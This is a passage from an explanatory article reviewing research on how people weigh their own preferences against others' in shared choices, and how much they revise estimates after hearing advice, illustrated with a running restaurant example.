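Ballyk tested two other possible reasons for matching the recipient. Some students might have wanted to leave the matter to chance, so she gave 93 other students a slider to set the probability of each option. About as many of them accommodated the recipient. Others might have wanted to avoid deciding, which would be more tempting for people who had not yet made the choices for themselves, but the order of the two tasks made no significant difference either. Students who used the slider to hedge over their own choices tended to accommodate a wider range of preferences, although they were not significantly more likely to accommodate at all.

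The students took part remotely and never met the recipient, so Ballyk expects her figures to be lower than they would be among people who know each other. The payment scheme may also have lowered them. Her 221 choosers shared two recipients, and she had told them that if several choosers were paired with one recipient, only one of their decisions would count for that recipient. Choosers who insisted on their own option were therefore certain to affect their own outcome but less certain to affect the recipient's.

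### Giving up one's favourite

Wang's thirteen studies suggest the opposite. In most of them, participants first named their favourite among several options and later chose one of those options, either for themselves or to share with someone whose tastes they did not know. Fewer people chose their favourite to share than for themselves.

| Participants | What they chose | Chose their favourite for themselves | Chose their favourite to share |
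|---|---|---|---|
| 296 online adults | Music for a car journey, alone or with strangers | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| 150 office workers in China | Yogurt, eaten alone or with a colleague | 85.3% | 66.7% |
| 203 students in Hong Kong | A film, alone or with a new roommate | 66.7% | 50.5% |
| 297 American adults | A bar snack, for oneself or to share with a friend | 88.4% | 57.0% |

The yogurt study is the most convincing of the four because its participants ate what they chose, while those in the other three only imagined the occasion. Research assistants approached people at lunch and offered four flavours, which people in an earlier test had considered equally popular. Participants in the sharing condition took two pots of the same flavour and ate them with the colleague sitting next to them.

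This can be called the opposite of egocentrism even though most people who were sharing still chose their favourite, because weighing both people equally would not normally require anyone to give up a favourite here. If Anna knows nothing about a new roommate's taste in films, her own taste is some evidence of what he will like, as Dawes argued about people's choices in general. Her favourite is the best choice for her and her best guess for him. If she weighs both people equally, she should choose it as often as she would for herself, unless she knows that her taste is unusual. Choosing something else suggests that she gives her own preferences less than equal weight or expects his taste to be the reverse of hers.

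People who gave up their favourites did not seem to be looking for a safe compromise. In the film study, 42 per cent of the sharers who gave up their favourite genre took their second choice, compared with 50 per cent of the people who gave up theirs when choosing for themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. In the snack study, they were no more likely than people choosing for themselves to switch to the most popular snack.

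Wang tested the role of knowledge directly by asking 582 British adults to imagine ordering a starter before a friend arrived.

| What the chooser knew | Ordered their own favourite |
|---|---|
| They were ordering only for themselves | 88.8% |
| The friend liked the same starter | 82.8% |
| The friend had no strong preference | 68.1% |
| The friend's taste was unknown | 65.0% |
| The friend did not like the chooser's favourite | 15.4% |

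Nearly everybody gave up a starter that the friend did not like, as equal weighting would often require. If Anna rates fries 9 and chicken 7, and her friend rates them 2 and 6, chicken has the higher total. The case where the friend had no strong preference is more revealing, because about a fifth of the participants still gave up their favourite, although ordering it would not have made the friend worse off. Some may have doubted that the friend was indifferent, but those who believed it made themselves worse off without helping anybody. Wang attributes this to a wish to see oneself as unselfish.

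People give up their favourite less often when they think the other person shares their tastes. Wang told 323 students in Hong Kong that they would watch a film clip over Zoom, either alone or with another participant. Those with a partner read that this person's tastes in things such as music, sport and food were either similar to or different from their own. Students chose their favourite genre 68.2 per cent of the time when watching alone, 60.4 per cent with a similar partner and 46.7 per cent with a dissimilar one. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. Projection helps to explain the result, since people who think that someone resembles them can expect their own favourite to please both of them.

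*Preemptive social influence* (2017), a conference presentation, also reports that people avoid their favourites less when they believe they are similar to others and when they live in a society that accepts large differences in power. They avoid their favourites more with close friends. The last finding is a little surprising, because close friends usually know each other's tastes and so have less need to choose cautiously.

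People may also give up their favourites for a romantic partner. In three studies in *Consuming together (versus separately) makes the heart grow fonder* (Garcia-Rada, Anik and Ariely, 2019), people chose an item that both they and their partner would have. They gave up their preferred option for one closer to their partner's taste more readily when the couple would consume it together than when each would have it separately. The researchers argue that eating together makes people think less about satisfying hunger and more about having an enjoyable evening, so their partner's reaction matters more.

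These couples moved towards something the partner would prefer, whereas people in Wang's studies of unknown tastes moved away from their own favourite without knowing what the other person wanted. The couples may have been generous, or they may have weighted both partners equally when they would otherwise have favoured themselves. The direction of the change doesn't show which, because a person's choice moves towards the partner's preference whether the weight on their own preference falls from 0.7 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 0.3.

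### What changes when the chooser knows the others' tastes

In the experiments that UC Riverside publicised, Sharaya Jones and Margaret Campbell varied what choosers knew about their companions. They asked 256 people to imagine choosing popcorn, either to eat alone or to share with friends. Among those who did not know what their friends liked, 49.5 per cent chose the sweet flavour, about the same as the 54.6 per cent among those choosing only for themselves. Among those who knew that their friends preferred sweet snacks, 83.5 per cent chose it. At least some people who would have preferred savoury popcorn must have gone along with what they knew the majority wanted, as they would if they gave everyone's preferences equal weight.

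The first of these comparisons doesn't contradict Wang. If some people who prefer sweet popcorn switch to savoury and about as many who prefer savoury switch to sweet, the total choosing each flavour hardly changes, even though many people have given up their favourite.

In another of their experiments, 584 people ranked several activities, then imagined a friend whose favourite was either the same as theirs or the activity they had ranked last. They chose among their top activity, their bottom activity and two they had not ranked. When the friend's favourite was the activity they had ranked last, their choice depended on who would be doing the activity.

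| Who would do the activity | Chose the friend's favourite |
|---|---|
| The chooser alone | 2.2% |
| The chooser and the friend together | 24.5% |
| The friend alone, as a gift | 71.7% |

Among those choosing for both, 38 per cent picked their own favourite and another 38 per cent picked one of the unranked activities. Picking one's own favourite isn't necessarily egocentric, because participants knew only that the friend's favourite was their own least favourite. Suppose the chooser rates her favourite 10 and her least favourite 1, the friend rates that least favourite 10, and every unknown rating is about 5. The chooser's favourite then scores 10 + 5 = 15 for the pair, the friend's favourite scores 1 + 10 = 11, and an unranked activity scores 5 + 5 = 10. Under these assumptions, equal weighting favours the chooser's own favourite, and the 62 per cent who chose something else gave up more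 than equal weighting required. Their choices would be easier to justify if they assumed that the friend would hate what they loved.

Many choosers avoid the conflict if they can. Jones and Campbell offered participants either a pack of one popcorn flavour or a pack of four flavours containing the same amount. When participants knew that a friend preferred the flavour they themselves liked least, 78.1 per cent chose the mixed pack to share with the friend, but only 33.0 per cent chose it as a gift. A mixed pack lets everybody eat what they like, so choosing it reveals very little about how much weight people give their own preferences. A group can also avoid the conflict by ordering several dishes, but not when it has to choose a single film to see together.

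The occasion also matters. In the last experiment, participants chose one of four bottles of wine, one of which was their own third choice but was labelled "the most popular". When the wine was for celebrating a friend's promotion with the friend, 47.5 per cent chose the popular bottle. When it was for celebrating their own promotion with the friend, 29.5 per cent did, not significantly more than the 24.0 per cent who chose it to drink alone. People seem to feel entitled to their own taste when the celebration is for them, and that is hard to call a bias, just as it would be on Anna's birthday.

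### When egocentric weighting appears, vanishes or reverses

Egocentric weighting is clearest when a chooser insists on her own option despite knowing that a stranger prefers another, as more than half of Ballyk's students did. It mostly disappears when she knows that her friends all want the same thing. It reverses when people share something with a companion who has no preference or whose taste they don't know, since many then give up a favourite that equal weighting would let them keep. Among friends with divided tastes, the result depends on the size of the group and who is choosing.

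In the six studies of *Wine for the Table* (Wu, Moore and Fitzsimons, 2019), one person chose wine, books or films for a group. The studies compared independent people, who see themselves mainly as separate individuals, with interdependent people, who see themselves mainly through their relationships with others. Interdependent choosers balanced their own and others' preferences in groups of any size. Independent choosers did the same in small groups but leaned towards their own preferences in larger ones.

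The University of Alberta's *Who buys the wine?* describes one of the tasks. Participants first did an exercise that encouraged them to think of themselves as either independent or interdependent, so the researchers assigned the outlook instead of relying on personality. They then imagined dining with friends who were evenly split between red and white wine, and spent a fixed budget on one bottle of each. Interdependent choosers spent the same on both. Independent choosers buying for six to nine people spent more on the colour they preferred, about 30 per cent more in one study. Moore describes this as hedging a little, not as an extreme choice.

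The 30 per cent is too much if the even split included the chooser, because equal spending would then be fair. If the split described only the other guests, the chooser's own preference creates a majority. With eight others divided four and four, five of the nine people would prefer her colour, and proportional spending would put 25 per cent more money into it. In that case, the independent choosers were nearly fair, and the interdependent ones did not count their own preference. But one extra vote matters more in a small group, so fair choosers would favour their own taste more in small groups than in large ones. The independent choosers did the reverse, splitting the money evenly in small groups and favouring their own taste in larger ones.

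Part of this shift may come from failing to adjust to group size. A chooser who always gives her own preferences a third of the weight is fair in a group of three, but in a group of eight she takes more than two and a half times her share. The researchers found that independent choosers paid less attention to the others as the group grew. Moore suggests that keeping track of everyone's preferences may become too hard, or that people may realise their self-interest is easier to hide in a crowd. When participants imagined choosing for a large group of wine experts, the independent ones balanced their choices again.

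Power has a similar effect. In three studies, *Balance or Highlight?* (Kim, 2025) found that people with little power balanced their own and others' preferences, whereas people with a lot of power tended to favour their own. The difference was smaller when people felt a greater need to justify their choice. Kim attributes the difference to how much each group relies on reasons or on feelings when deciding.

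## Why do people favour their own preferences, and what reduces it?

Suppose Ben and Cara have told Anna how they rate both restaurants, and she books the Thai one anyway. Projection cannot explain her choice, because she no longer has to guess what they like. Four other explanations are possible, and each makes a different prediction. She may care more about her own evening than about theirs. She may sincerely believe that Thai is the fair choice. She may know their ratings but not how much a disappointing dinner would bother them. Or she may have heard the ratings but hardly thought about them.

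| Explanation | Prediction | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | People favour themselves only when they gain by it | Let people choose for others when they have nothing to gain |
| Egocentric fairness | People favour standards that suit them, even on behalf of strangers | Give people an interest in a standard but no stake in their own choice |
| Interpersonal uncertainty | People favour whoever's gains they can judge best | Vary how much people know about others' gains |
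| Limited attention | People neglect others whether or not it flatters them | Remind people of each other person without telling them anything new |

### Self-interest

Some people clearly put themselves first. About a fifth of the people Agranov and colleagues tested counted as selfish when benefiting a stranger cost money. It is harder to tell whether people who talk about fairness are also serving themselves.

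Bediou and Scherer (2014), in *Egocentric Fairness Perception*, studied this with 36 students in Geneva who played an ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Before each round, the students did arithmetic problems to earn money for a shared pot. A computer posing as the other player adjusted its own score so that the student had earned either about 72 per cent of the pot or about 24 per cent. The fair split then depended on whether fairness meant equality, with half for each player, or equity, with shares in proportion to what each had earned.

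Students who proposed how to divide the pot kept 64 per cent of it on average when they had earned most of the money, and 46 per cent when they had earned little. Had they given equal weight to an equal split and a split in proportion to earnings, they would have kept 61 and 37 per cent. Their actual shares imply that they gave equality a weight of about 36 per cent when they had earned most of the money and about 85 per cent when they had earned little.

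This shift appeared only among the 12 students whom a questionnaire classed as individualists, who care mainly about their own outcomes, and not among the 18 prosocial students. We would expect this if people switch standards to get more money, although the groups were small and proposers also had to consider which offers the other player might reject. When the students received equal or equitable offers, their ratings of how fair these were were also biased towards their own interests, but the bias did not affect which offers they accepted. They earned nothing from the ratings, so self-interest alone does not easily explain this bias.

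### A sense of fairness bent by interest

Psychologists and economists have studied self-serving ideas of fairness since the 1970s. *Egocentric Norm Adoption* (Neuber, 2021) traces the research to Messick and Sentis (1979), who asked people to imagine that they and someone else had worked for different lengths of time and to judge what each should earn. Participants tended to favour themselves. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) and Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) linked the same bias to failed negotiations, in which each side gives too little credit to the other's arguments. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) reported a successful replication.

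In one of these bargaining experiments, Babcock and her co-authors (1995) found that the bias was no longer statistically significant when people learned which side they were on only after reading the instructions. A purely selfish negotiator would make the most of her position whenever she learned of it, so this result suggests that people who already know their side take in the information differently and end up believing their own case.

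These negotiators still had something to gain from their beliefs. Neuber removed that motive by arranging 372 people, mostly students, in pairs around a circle. Each pair divided points between the members of the next pair, and the last pair decided for the first. The points were worth money, but nobody could affect their own payment or that of the people who decided for them.

Each participant made two decisions, each a choice among 20 ways to divide points between two recipients. One decision was between equality and efficiency, with options ranging from 200 points each to 990 for one recipient and 10 for the other. The other was between equality and equity. One recipient had won 1,000 points for the pair by estimating the number of dots on a screen, and the options ranged from an even split to 975 points for the winner and 25 for the partner. Before deciding, participants learned their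 role in their own pair, so they knew whether they would gain or lose if others favoured equality.

| Decision | Participant's own role | Median choice for the two strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality or efficiency | Gains from efficiency | 775 and 110 points |
| Equality or efficiency | Gains from equality | 585 and 150 points |
| Equality or equity | Gains from equity | 600 and 400 points |
| Equality or equity | Gains from equality | 500 and 500 points |

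When deciding for strangers, people therefore tended to apply the standard that would have benefited themselves. The average choices differed by 0.37 standard deviations in the efficiency decision and 0.47 in the equity decision. These are moderate effects, and most of the variation in people's choices was unrelated to their roles. Favouritism towards people in the same position cannot explain the differences, because each participant shared a different role with each recipient. Those who followed their own interests therefore favoured a different person in each decision.

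Neuber also paid participants for accurate guesses about what others had chosen, and the guesses were biased in much the same way. When he controlled for the guesses, the effect of people's roles on their choices fell by more than half. He concludes that the bias is largely unconscious. The guesses came after the choices, so participants may have assumed that others had chosen as they had. Even so, the biased guesses suggest that participants did not see their own choices as self-serving. Self-reported altruism was almost unrelated to the bias in choices, which also counts against self-interest as the explanation. People who said they usually try to see things from others' point of view were less biased.

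Another possible explanation is that some participants acted as if choosing a standard would make the group that decided for them choose it too. Neuber suggests testing this by letting a computer determine some people's payments. If the bias then shrinks, part of it comes from a wish to influence other people.

Anna might hold a biased standard of this kind. If she usually has the strongest tastes, she may have come to believe that a group should go wherever someone will be delighted. Under that rule, the group should choose Thai, because she rated it 9. To test this, a friend could ask her to choose for three strangers with the same ratings as Anna, Ben and Cara. If she picks Italian for them, she more likely chose Thai for her own group out of self-interest. If she picks Thai again, she probably believes in the rule.

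A person's own tastes can also affect how much she helps others, even when she knows what they want. In a related experiment that Neuber describes, he and Hofmeier let people pay to spare someone else from eating food that contained dried insects. They knew how much the other person would pay to avoid each item, but they still paid more when they would have paid more to avoid it themselves. They were hardly being selfish, since they were spending their own money on a stranger.

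### Not knowing how much others gain or lose

A person who weighs everybody equally may still favour herself if she is unsure how much others benefit. Suppose Anna has a $100 gift card to divide with Ben. Each dollar on the card is worth 80 cents to her, and she thinks it is equally likely to be worth 40 cents or $1.20 to Ben.

| Amount Anna keeps | Total benefit if Ben values it little | Total benefit if Ben values it highly | Average |
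|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| $50 | $60 | $100 | $80 |
| $0 | $40 | $120 | $80 |

The average is the same in every row, but keeping the whole card is the only choice without risk. If Anna dislikes risk, she will keep it, although a dollar's benefit to Ben counts as much to her as a dollar's benefit to herself. Chakraborty and Henkel express this idea as a choice of x, the amount she keeps, that maximises the expected value of

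U(v_A·x + v_B·(100 − x)).

Here v_A and v_B are the values of a dollar to Anna and to Ben, and U is a function that rises ever more slowly, which represents dislike of risk. If Anna is a little unsure about v_A, more unsure about v_B, and expects the two to be equal on average, the model predicts that she will keep more than half of the money but not all of it.

To test this, Chakraborty and Henkel had 120 people make two decisions. In one, they divided $100 in gift card money between themselves and another person, and kept $69 on average. In the other, they divided the same sum on paper, but nobody received the card. Instead, each participant was paid the total value of both shares, based on the price each person had put on a $100 card. For example, someone who valued the card at $80, assigned herself $60 and assigned $40 to a person who valued it at $90 would earn 60% of $80 plus 40% of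 $90, or $84. Participants assigned themselves $64 on average, and those who kept more in the real division tended to assign themselves more on paper (correlation 0.71).

Selfishness towards the other person cannot explain the $64, because that person had nothing to lose. Participants' answers shifted as expected when the researchers changed the unusual payment rule, so they were not ignoring it. But the incentives were weak, because the researchers would carry out a decision for only one participant. A participant who thought others valued gift cards less than she did would also have assigned herself more, even if she did not mind risk.

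The two figures don't show that uncertainty accounts for $14 of the $19 that people kept beyond an even split. Chakraborty and Henkel caution against this kind of reasoning. In a similar experiment on favouring members of one's own social group, uncertainty and group loyalty each had less influence when both were present than alone. Moral scruples matter too. When the other person had already earned the $100, 22 per cent of participants took nothing for themselves in the real division, compared with 3 per cent in the hypothetical one.

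Another experiment varied the uncertainty directly. The researchers first asked people how many tedious computer tasks they would do to earn $10. Another 120 participants then divided $10 between two pairs of these people. In one pair, both would do 12 tasks; in the other, one would do 4 and the other 22. On average, the participants gave 60 per cent to the predictable pair, although the other pair would do slightly more work in total. This is good evidence that people avoid uncertainty about others' gains, because the participants had no money of their own at stake.

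Other researchers suspect that people use uncertainty as an excuse to be selfish. Exley, whose work Agranov and colleagues summarise, found that people became more reluctant to give to a charity as the donation became riskier, and concluded that risk serves as such an excuse. But Chakraborty and Henkel's participants favoured themselves on paper even when nobody else was affected, so they needed no excuse. Chakraborty and Henkel also cite Kappes and colleagues (2018), who varied how much people knew about a recipient's wealth and found evidence against the idea that people exploit this uncertainty to be selfish.

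This explanation applies less clearly to a shared dinner. Anna can reduce her uncertainty about Ben's benefit by giving him less money, but when she chooses a restaurant he eats there too, so she is uncertain about his evening whichever one she picks. Dislike of risk will favour Thai only if she is surer how he would react to it. In Wang's studies, not knowing a companion's tastes made people give up their own favourite more often. Uncertainty can still favour Anna's preference if it leads her to underestimate how strong the others' preferences are.

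### Not thinking about the others

Most evidence for limited attention comes from studies of credit for shared work, not of shared choices. Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked husbands and wives how much of various household activities each was responsible for, and the shares they claimed added up to more than 100 per cent. Attention explains this because people notice and remember what they did themselves better than what others did. People may also claim too much because it flatters them, but vanity is a poor explanation for why they overestimate their part in bad outcomes too, which attention does explain.

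People also tend to think of the rest of a group as a single unit. If Anna sees the choice of dinner as between "me" and "them", she may give her own ratings half the total weight, however many people are coming. This would help explain why independent choosers favoured themselves more in larger groups.

Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006), in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*, tested a simple remedy, having people think about each of the others individually. They emailed people who had published academic articles with three to six authors, and 197 replied. Some estimated only their own share of the work. The others first wrote their co-authors' initials, considered what each had contributed, and then estimated everyone's share.

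To compare teams of different sizes, the researchers multiplied each author's claim by the number of authors, so that 30 per cent of a four-author article became 120 per cent. The average was 140 per cent among authors who thought only about themselves and 123 per cent among those prompted to consider their co-authors. An average above 100 doesn't prove exaggeration, because first authors, who usually do the most, were among the most likely to reply. The difference between the groups is still informative, because the researchers assigned articles to them at random. But the prompted authors also had to give everybody a share, so they may have claimed less as much to make the shares add up as because they were thinking about their co-authors.

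Thinking about each of the other members can lead people to claim too little credit if they were not biased to begin with. In another experiment, 34 groups of four wrote an essay together, with two members writing 15 sentences each and two writing 5. Everybody could see who was writing. Without a prompt, the shares that members claimed added up to about 102 per cent, so there was hardly any bias. When prompted to think about each of the others, members claimed only about 84 per cent in total.

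Considering others also made some people less happy with the group. Among essay writers who had considered the others, those who had written the most rated their enjoyment 3.65 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for those who had written the least. There was no significant difference among people who had thought only about themselves. Similarly, the authors who claimed the most credit were less interested in working with their team again, but only if they had considered their co-authors. The effect was especially strong in cooperative groups. At dinner, going through everybody's wishes might remind Cara that she has given way the last three times.

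### When taking others' perspective backfires

The same three researchers found a more serious problem when people competed for something. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes their experiments, in which participants had to decide how to divide a scarce resource fairly. Half judged how much it would be fair for them to take. The other half first considered what would be fair for others, then wrote down a fair amount for each party.

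Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, report that prompting people to consider others' perspectives made their judgements less egocentric but their behaviour more selfish. They said it was fair for them to take less, but then took more. Measuring only their fairness judgements would have made the prompt look effective.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), by the same researchers, argues that this happens because thinking about other people also means thinking about what they are likely to do. Especially in competitive settings, people expect others to be selfish and act selfishly in response. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara each argue for a restaurant and the most insistent person wins. If Anna imagines Ben's point of view, she may realise that he will push hard for Italian, and so push harder for Thai herself. If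 Anna alone chooses the restaurant, she has no rival to anticipate, so imagining Ben's point of view is probably safer.

### When the others won't say what they want

Asking people what they would like is better than imagining it, but they may not answer. Korde and Langlois, in *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?*, describe research by Liu and Min (2020), who found that people who ask usually want to hear a preference, but those asked often say that anywhere is fine, hoping to seem easygoing. This makes the asker less likely to invite them again, unless the asker has a strong preference and is happy to be left to choose.

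In *You Must Have a Preference*, Kim, Zwebner and colleagues (2023) ran six studies of joint decisions, both imagined and real. People whose companion claimed to have no preference assumed that the companion was hiding one, and that it probably differed from their own. They found the decision harder, liked the companion less, and chose something they themselves liked less, which reduced their enjoyment. People who said they had no preference did not expect any of this.

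Such disbelief can leave a group worse off. Suppose only Anna and Ben are eating, and Ben would truly rate either restaurant 6. Anna rates Thai 9 and Italian 6, so Thai has a total of 15 and Italian 12. But if she suspects that Ben would secretly rate Thai 4 and Italian 8, she expects totals of 13 and 14 and chooses Italian. She gives up three points, and Ben gains nothing. Such disbelief may be why some people in Wang's restaurant study gave up their favourite starter even for a friend who had no strong preference.

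Kim and her co-authors told Lanzrath and Holz, in *Why Declaring Your Dinner Choice Matters*, that the closeness of the relationship made no difference, but that in one study the effects were stronger for choosers with weak preferences. They advise people who really don't mind to rule out an option or two, or to mention what they usually enjoy. A companion can also give the chooser a reason to please herself, for example by suggesting that she pick this weekend's film and he pick next weekend's.

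### Which remedy fits which cause

If Anna doesn't know how strongly the others feel, they should tell her. "I'd rather not have Thai" is less useful than "I'd leave hungry". People seem to want this kind of information. Chakraborty and Henkel let participants learn either which social group the recipients belonged to or how much work the recipients would do for the money, and 81 per cent chose to learn about the work. Two interventions known to increase generosity, contact with a recipient and giving to an identifiable person, both lowered the uncertainty that people reported.

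If Anna has not thought about the others, she can go through them by name before she chooses. This should help most in a large group, where individuals are easy to overlook, and add little when she is sitting with three people and can see their ratings.

When the bias comes from people's sense of fairness, the bargaining research suggests agreeing on a rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. The three friends could agree to average their ratings before they see the list of restaurants. Asking Anna to take the others' perspective is less reliable. Neuber's less biased participants described a habit of considering other people's views, which is different from following an instruction to do so. In Epley, Caruso and Bazerman's research, such an instruction changed what people called fair but did not make them take less.

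Self-interest is the hardest cause to address, because more information or a reminder won't change the mind of someone who knows what the others want and doesn't care. The group can take turns choosing, so that nobody has to be generous on any particular evening, or it can ask an outsider to choose, since an outsider has nothing to gain from the dinner. Neuber's results suggest avoiding an outsider who is usually in Anna's position.

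## How far do people move once they hear what the others think?

Telling Anna how strongly everyone feels will help only if she changes her mind when she hears it. Researchers know most about how people revise estimates of facts, because they can compare each estimate with the truth. Suppose Anna thinks the walk to the restaurant takes 30 minutes. Ben says 20, and she changes her estimate to 27. Her weight of advice is

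(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate),

or (27 − 30) / (20 − 30) = 0.3. She would score 0 if she ignored Ben and 1 if she adopted his figure.

In the usual experiment, a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then estimates again. The formula gives no answer when both people start with the same figure. If Ben's remark leads Anna to raise her estimate to 31 minutes, the formula gives −0.1, which researchers usually record as 0. This rule keeps the average from ever being negative and makes it slightly overstate how much people listen.

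The average shift can also differ from how far any individual moved. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, cite evidence that people often do not move at all, occasionally go about halfway and sometimes adopt the advice outright. If five people out of ten ignore the advice, four go halfway and one adopts it, the average shift is 30 per cent of the way to the advice, although nobody moved by that amount.

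### Good, average and poor advisers

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39 per cent of the way towards the advice. They moved 32 per cent when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral, and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, though very few of the studies included children or older people.

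Researchers may not have published some studies that found little movement. When Bailey and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimates fell to 29, 36 and 41 per cent.

The small gap between poor and neutral advisers fits an idea from Yaniv and Kleinberger's original paper on egocentric discounting. They thought that people weigh the risk of bad advice from an average adviser more heavily than the chance of good advice, and so treat average advisers much like bad ones. The evidence is mixed, because Bailey and colleagues treat the two figures as equal in their discussion but found a difference between them in their statistical model.

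In 111 of the 129 samples, participants received the advice through a computer, and in only two did they meet the adviser face to face, so these are also not studies of conversation.

### When is moving less than halfway a mistake?

Moving halfway is the best policy when both people are equally good judges. Let A be Anna's typical error and B be Ben's. If their errors are independent and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives Ben's estimate a weight of

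A² / (A² + B²).

If Anna and Ben are both typically wrong by 6 minutes, each should give the other's estimate a weight of 0.5. If Anna knows the route and is typically wrong by 5 minutes, while Ben is typically wrong by 10, her weight on his estimate should be 25/125, or 0.2. She should then move a fifth of the way towards him, and he should move four fifths of the way towards her.

The formula also works backwards, from the distance people moved to the adviser who would have justified it.

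| How experimenters described the adviser | Average shift | The shift is right if the adviser's typical error is |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 32% | 1.46 times one's own |
| Neutral | 37% | 1.30 times one's own |
| High quality | 48% | 1.04 times one's own |

Participants may well have been right to move only 32 per cent towards somebody described as a novice. Their shift towards experts is harder to justify, because it would be right only if the experts made slightly larger errors than the participants did.

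The neutral advisers were mostly other participants. The right shifts for any two people add up to 100 per cent, as they do for Anna and Ben, so people paired at random should move halfway on average. A shift of 37 per cent is therefore too small for the participants as a whole, although a small shift by one person isn't necessarily a mistake.

How much accuracy people lose this way depends on whether they all move by the same amount, and most of the loss comes from those who don't move at all. With two equally good judges, someone who moves halfway cuts her average squared error to 50 per cent of what it would be alone. Someone who moves 39 per cent of the way does only trivially worse, cutting it to 52 per cent. But the ten people in the earlier example, half of whom ignored the advice, would cut theirs only to 80 per cent, compared with 58 per cent if each had moved 30 per cent of the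 way.

Even a group whose members weigh their own and others' views equally can go wrong if they start with the same error. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) had 600 people in groups of four estimate a room's temperature from a thermometer over 25 rounds. The thermometer was always right, but participants had heard that it might not be, and its reading could be anywhere from 50 to 250, with no unit given. First estimates tended to be too low, presumably because people expected a room to be at an ordinary temperature. The error a group's members shared at the start predicted how wrong they were after seeing one another's estimates.

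### Discounting an adviser of known accuracy

Participants in most advice studies know little about the adviser, so they may have good reason to doubt the advice. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, removed much of that doubt. In two experiments, 89 people watched a cloud of dots for half a second and judged which way some of them were drifting. They rated their confidence, saw a computer-generated adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. Each participant worked with seven advisers in turn. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less accurate. The other five matched the participant's accuracy but mostly differed in how confident they were or how well their confidence predicted their accuracy.

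In the first experiment, people had to learn from experience how good each adviser was. In the second, they saw on a screen in advance how accurate and how confident both they and the adviser were. This information made almost no difference to the average weight of advice, which was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. Both figures were below 0.5, the right weight given that the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants.

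Advice still raised the share of accurate answers, from 42 to 51 per cent in the first experiment and from 43 to 53 per cent in the second. To see how much more people could have gained, Zonca and colleagues built a statistical model that calculated the best final answer on each trial from the information the participant had. They estimated the accuracy gains that people missed at 13 per cent on average, with a range from 2 to 28 per cent. People missed the most with the most accurate adviser. Participants who knew how good this adviser was gained 17 points from its advice, but they ended up 10 points below the model and 4 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

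### Why people hold on to their own estimate

Anna knows why she thinks the walk takes 30 minutes, but not why Ben says 20. Perhaps people give more weight to an estimate when they know the reasons for it. This would explain why they take more advice on difficult tasks and on subjects they know little about. But Wang and Du cite studies in which people discounted advice even in unfamiliar situations, where they had hardly any reasons of their own. Zonca's participants also discounted advice, even when they knew how often each party was right, which ought to matter more than either party's reasons.

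A first estimate may also act as an anchor, whether or not people move away from it in steps. Writing down an answer made Deutsch and Gerard's participants much harder to sway. However, Wang and Du point out that people also discount advice they receive before seeing the question, when they have no estimate to anchor on. Anchoring does little to explain why some people ignore the advice completely while others adopt it.

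Wang and Du think people move only part of the way towards advice because they are confident in themselves and have little trust in an adviser they know nothing about. Their participants estimated the number of coins in photographs of a glass, saw some advice and estimated again. The average weight of advice was 0.24 among 50 people who knew nothing about the adviser, and confidence and trust together accounted for about half of the variation among them. In a second study, blurred photographs made people less confident and raised the weight of advice from 0.36 to 0.45. In a third, the weight was 0.51 when people believed the adviser was trained and 0.20 when they believed the adviser was untrained.

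The second and third studies are more convincing than the first because the researchers varied how hard the task was and who gave the advice. In the first study, participants rated their trust after revising their estimates, and people may rate advice more highly because they have just followed it. Wang and Du also describe these participants as very confident, but their average confidence rating was 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6, only slightly above the midpoint.

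Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation either. Zonca's most overconfident participants discounted advice the most. But telling people how accurate they had been reduced the gap between their confidence and their accuracy from 23 points to 16, and they still discounted advice as much as before. Zonca and colleagues conclude that people make two separate errors. They start with too much weight on their own judgement, whoever the adviser is, and then respond too weakly to what they know about that adviser. Compared with the model, participants underused the adviser's confidence about seven times as much as their own.

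That describes the behaviour better than it explains it. Some participants may also have been warier of a computer-generated adviser than they would be of a friend.

### Pairs who have to agree

In all these experiments, one person has the last word and can ignore the other without social consequences. Haller, Bang and colleagues (2018), in *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, instead studied pairs of friends, boys aged 8 to 17, who had to settle on one answer. On each of 256 trials, both saw two brief displays and privately judged which one contained a pattern with slightly more contrast than the rest. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked until they agreed on an answer, and they took turns entering it.

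The boy who entered the answer chose his own original answer 48.7 per cent of the time in the younger pairs and 47.4 per cent in the older ones, so neither group favoured their own answers. This is weak evidence that the boys were fair-minded, because when two people disagree about two options, the joint answer must match one of them. Two stubborn boys would also score about half, as long as neither exploited his turn at the controls.

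The quality of the joint answers is better evidence. Haller and colleagues measured each boy's sensitivity, meaning how reliably his answers followed the difference in contrast. If both members of a pair know how reliable their own impressions are on each trial and tell each other truthfully, the pair's sensitivity should be

(s₁ + s₂) / √2,

where s₁ and s₂ are their individual sensitivities. Two equally good boys could do 41 per cent better together than alone. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.4, the pair would reach only 0.99, so the better boy might as well decide by himself. The older pairs achieved 100 per cent of this benchmark and the younger pairs 94 per cent, which was not significantly different from the 101 per cent that adult pairs had reached in an earlier study.

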